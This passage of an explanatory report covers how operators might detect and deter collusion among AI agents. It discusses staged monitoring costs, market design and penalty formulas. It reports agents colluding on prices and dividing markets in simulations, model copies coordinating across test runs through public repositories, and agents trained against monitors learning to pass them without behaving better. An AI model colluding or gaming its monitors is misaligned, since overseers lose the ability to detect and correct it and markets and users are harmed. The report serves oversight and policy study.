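| Population statistic | Message counts, the spread of prices, or Ψ if the log is long enough | Access to everyone's logs; little computing | Keeping records for longer and running a targeted test |
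| Targeted test | A regret audit, replayed messages or activation probes | Computing for each group, and access to costs, prompts or model internals | A short hold that the operator can reverse |
| Human review | Reading transcripts and questioning the agents' owners | Hours or days of skilled work per case | Suspension, a fine or referral to an authority |

An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose 100 out of a million episodes are harmful. The population statistic costs $0.001 per episode and flags 90% of the harmful episodes and 5% of the harmless ones. The targeted test costs $1 and flags 60% of the harmful episodes it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. A human review costs $200.

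| | Targeted test on everything | Statistic first, then targeted test |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted tests | 1,000,000 | 50,085 |
| Cases for human review | 10,059 | 554 |
| Harmful episodes found | 60 | 54 |
| Total cost | $3.01 million | $162,000 |
| Cost per harmful episode found | $50,200 | $3,000 |

The staged system misses six more harmful episodes but costs about a twentieth as much. The saving depends on the two tests making different mistakes. If they tend to flag the same honest teams, so that the second test flags 10% of those the first test flagged instead of 1%, reviewers would face about 5,050 cases, of which 54 are harmful.

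Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested a sorting system of this kind in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*. Most of them work for a company that monitors AI agents. They ran an early-stage auditing system 220 times on artificial documents, some containing deliberate errors. Fixed rules sent 10,210 findings to automatic tracking and 243 to people, which cut the number reviewers had to read by a factor of 43. However, the monitors could not distinguish documents with deliberate errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. The experiment therefore shows that sorting can reduce reviewers' workload, but not that the dangerous cases reach them.

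The response to suspected harm can become stricter as the evidence improves. Tomašev and colleagues propose automated overseers that flag anomalies, a second automated layer that can freeze an account or transaction while it gathers data, and human experts who handle the hardest cases. Idowu and colleagues suggest first limiting a suspect agent to low-value deals, then excluding it for a fixed period, and barring it permanently only for repeated or severe violations.

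A flood of requests or a market crash leaves no time for this sequence, so an operator may have to act on the first statistic alone, for example by limiting each agent's request rate or briefly delaying each trade. A mistaken delay of a few seconds does little damage in most markets. Stopping a service that many companies share is a much bigger step, and Reid and colleagues point out that an operator's legal protection for doing so is unclear.

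Whichever tests an operator chooses, agents trained against a monitor may learn to satisfy it without behaving any better, as Anderson warns.

### What is in use

Developers publish safety test results in documents called system cards. Anderson, writing in late August 2026, found almost no tests of groups of agents in them. The exceptions were some basic capability tests in Anthropic's card for its Opus 5 model and the Vending Bench Arena competition. Tests of single agents might reveal the same bad behaviour, but they can't show how a large group would develop.

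Monitoring has the same limitation. Even after the Hugging Face attack, Anderson knew of no monitoring protocol that did more than assess each agent's record separately. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

Companies that use agents in their business can buy monitoring products such as LangSmith and Langfuse. According to Boston and colleagues, these products record an agent's steps, track delays and computing use, and can have a language model grade the results. They help a company find faults in its own system, which is a different task from finding coordination with agents elsewhere. OpenTelemetry, an open standard, defines a common format for some of these records, so companies that agreed to pool their logs would already have part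 of a shared format.

Identification has made more progress in payments. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, which lets participating merchants and banks recognise when an agent, not the cardholder, makes a purchase. For agents in general, Reid and colleagues find that technical standards for identity exist but that no widely trusted body issues the credentials. They compare this with website encryption, which became nearly universal after a free service, Let's Encrypt, began issuing certificates automatically.

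### The case for rules and market design

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, consider safe individual agents essential but want equally serious investment in the incentives that agents share. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on return with the day's catch. Next time, fewer boats will turn back. A monitor could identify the ten boats, but the boats that turn back will keep losing to them unless someone changes what the ten gain by carrying on.

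A good rule can also make detection unnecessary. In Anthropic's flooded queue, a limit of one request a minute per agent would have ended the race, and nobody would have needed to work out whether the agents were coordinating. Reid and colleagues recommend quotas, rationing or charges for shared resources. They want the infrastructure to enforce these measures, because a company that voluntarily limits its own agents leaves more of the resource for its competitors.

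Market design can make collusion harder before it starts. Idowu and colleagues give several examples from human markets:

- In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut its partners without their noticing in time to retaliate, which makes the cartel less stable.
- The European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing planned price rises, which had allowed them to signal to one another.
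- Three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company entered the market in 2012. They then launched low-cost brands of their own.

A similar remedy might work on Anthropic's silent sellers. A marketplace could show prices to buyers but not to competing sellers, although a seller could get around this by sending an agent posing as a buyer. Hiding the prices would also take away the data that outside researchers depend on.

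Tomašev and colleagues go further and propose designing whole markets for agents. Each agent would have a lasting identity and signed credentials, such as proof of completed deals. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that broke the rules and might ban transactions with unregistered ones. Auctions would allocate scarce resources, and a separate currency could partly shield the human economy from a crash in the agents' markets. Liability rules are harder to design, because the fault may lie with the model, the software around it, the user's request, a hacker, or the interaction between agents.

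Rules might also address harms that coordination detectors are not designed to find. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes Project Deal, a week-long market in December 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude agents traded belongings for 69 employees. In some runs, a coin toss decided whether a person got a stronger or a weaker model. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. People with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage and rated their deals as almost equally fair. No agent broke a rule or colluded, so even a perfect collusion detector would have missed this disadvantage.

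Baronchelli considers the central problem political. Nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of bargains between agents, even though people authorise each bargain their own agents make. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would rather give different powers to different institutions and make sure people who are harmed can reach someone with the authority to correct the harm.

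### Why rules still need evidence

Unlike a quota, a ban on price fixing needs separate enforcement. Idowu and colleagues explain that in human markets, penalties come after an authority has detected and established collusion. Supporters of monitoring can therefore reply that many of the proposed rules would have little effect without monitoring.

*Institutional AI* tested this with pairs of simulated companies run by language models. Each company chose how much of two products to make, so a pair could collude by taking one product each. The researchers ran three versions of the market 90 times each and graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). With no rules, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the companies' instructions did not reliably reduce collusion. In the third version, software checked the published quantities, prices and market shares for signs of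 a divided market, and flagged companies faced a warning, then a fine, then suspension. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs in that version.

The average grade in that version was still 1.8, close to "moderate". The penalties and the measure of the result also both relied on market data, so some companies may have learned to avoid the pattern that triggered penalties without competing much harder. Even so, the difference in results between the written ban and the enforced one is strong evidence that a rule needs some way of detecting breaches.

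The paper gives a condition under which penalties should deter a company that cares only about profit:

p · S ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is the extra profit from colluding in each round, p is the chance that evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the cost of that penalty. If collusion brings in an extra $100 and the chance of a penalty is 45%, the penalty must cost at least $222.

This leaves out penalties that fall on honest companies by mistake. If they face a penalty with probability f, honesty pays only when

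(p − f) · S ≥ Δπ.

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the minimum penalty barely changes, to $227. With a detector that flags 88% of colluders and 85% of honest companies, the minimum rises to $3,333, and honest companies would lose an average of $2,833 a round. Better detection therefore allows milder penalties. If a detector flags both groups at the same rate, no penalty will deter collusion.

One way to avoid having to prove an agreement is to penalise an outcome directly. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which competing platforms that learned by trial and error lost points for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. But in a real market, the same rule would punish a company that charged more for a better product.

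Imposing a penalty also requires identifying what or whom to penalise. *How to Count AIs* argues that the first legal question after any harm is which AI caused it, and that the law therefore needs to tie every AI action to a human or organisation. Otherwise, as Idowu and colleagues note, a developer could make a tiny change to a penalised model and release it under a new name with a clean record.

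Even the right to a remedy, which Baronchelli wants, depends on someone seeing more than one agent's record. The employee whose agent got $38 for the bike had no reason to complain. Anthropic discovered the unfairness only because it ran the market more than once and could compare the results.
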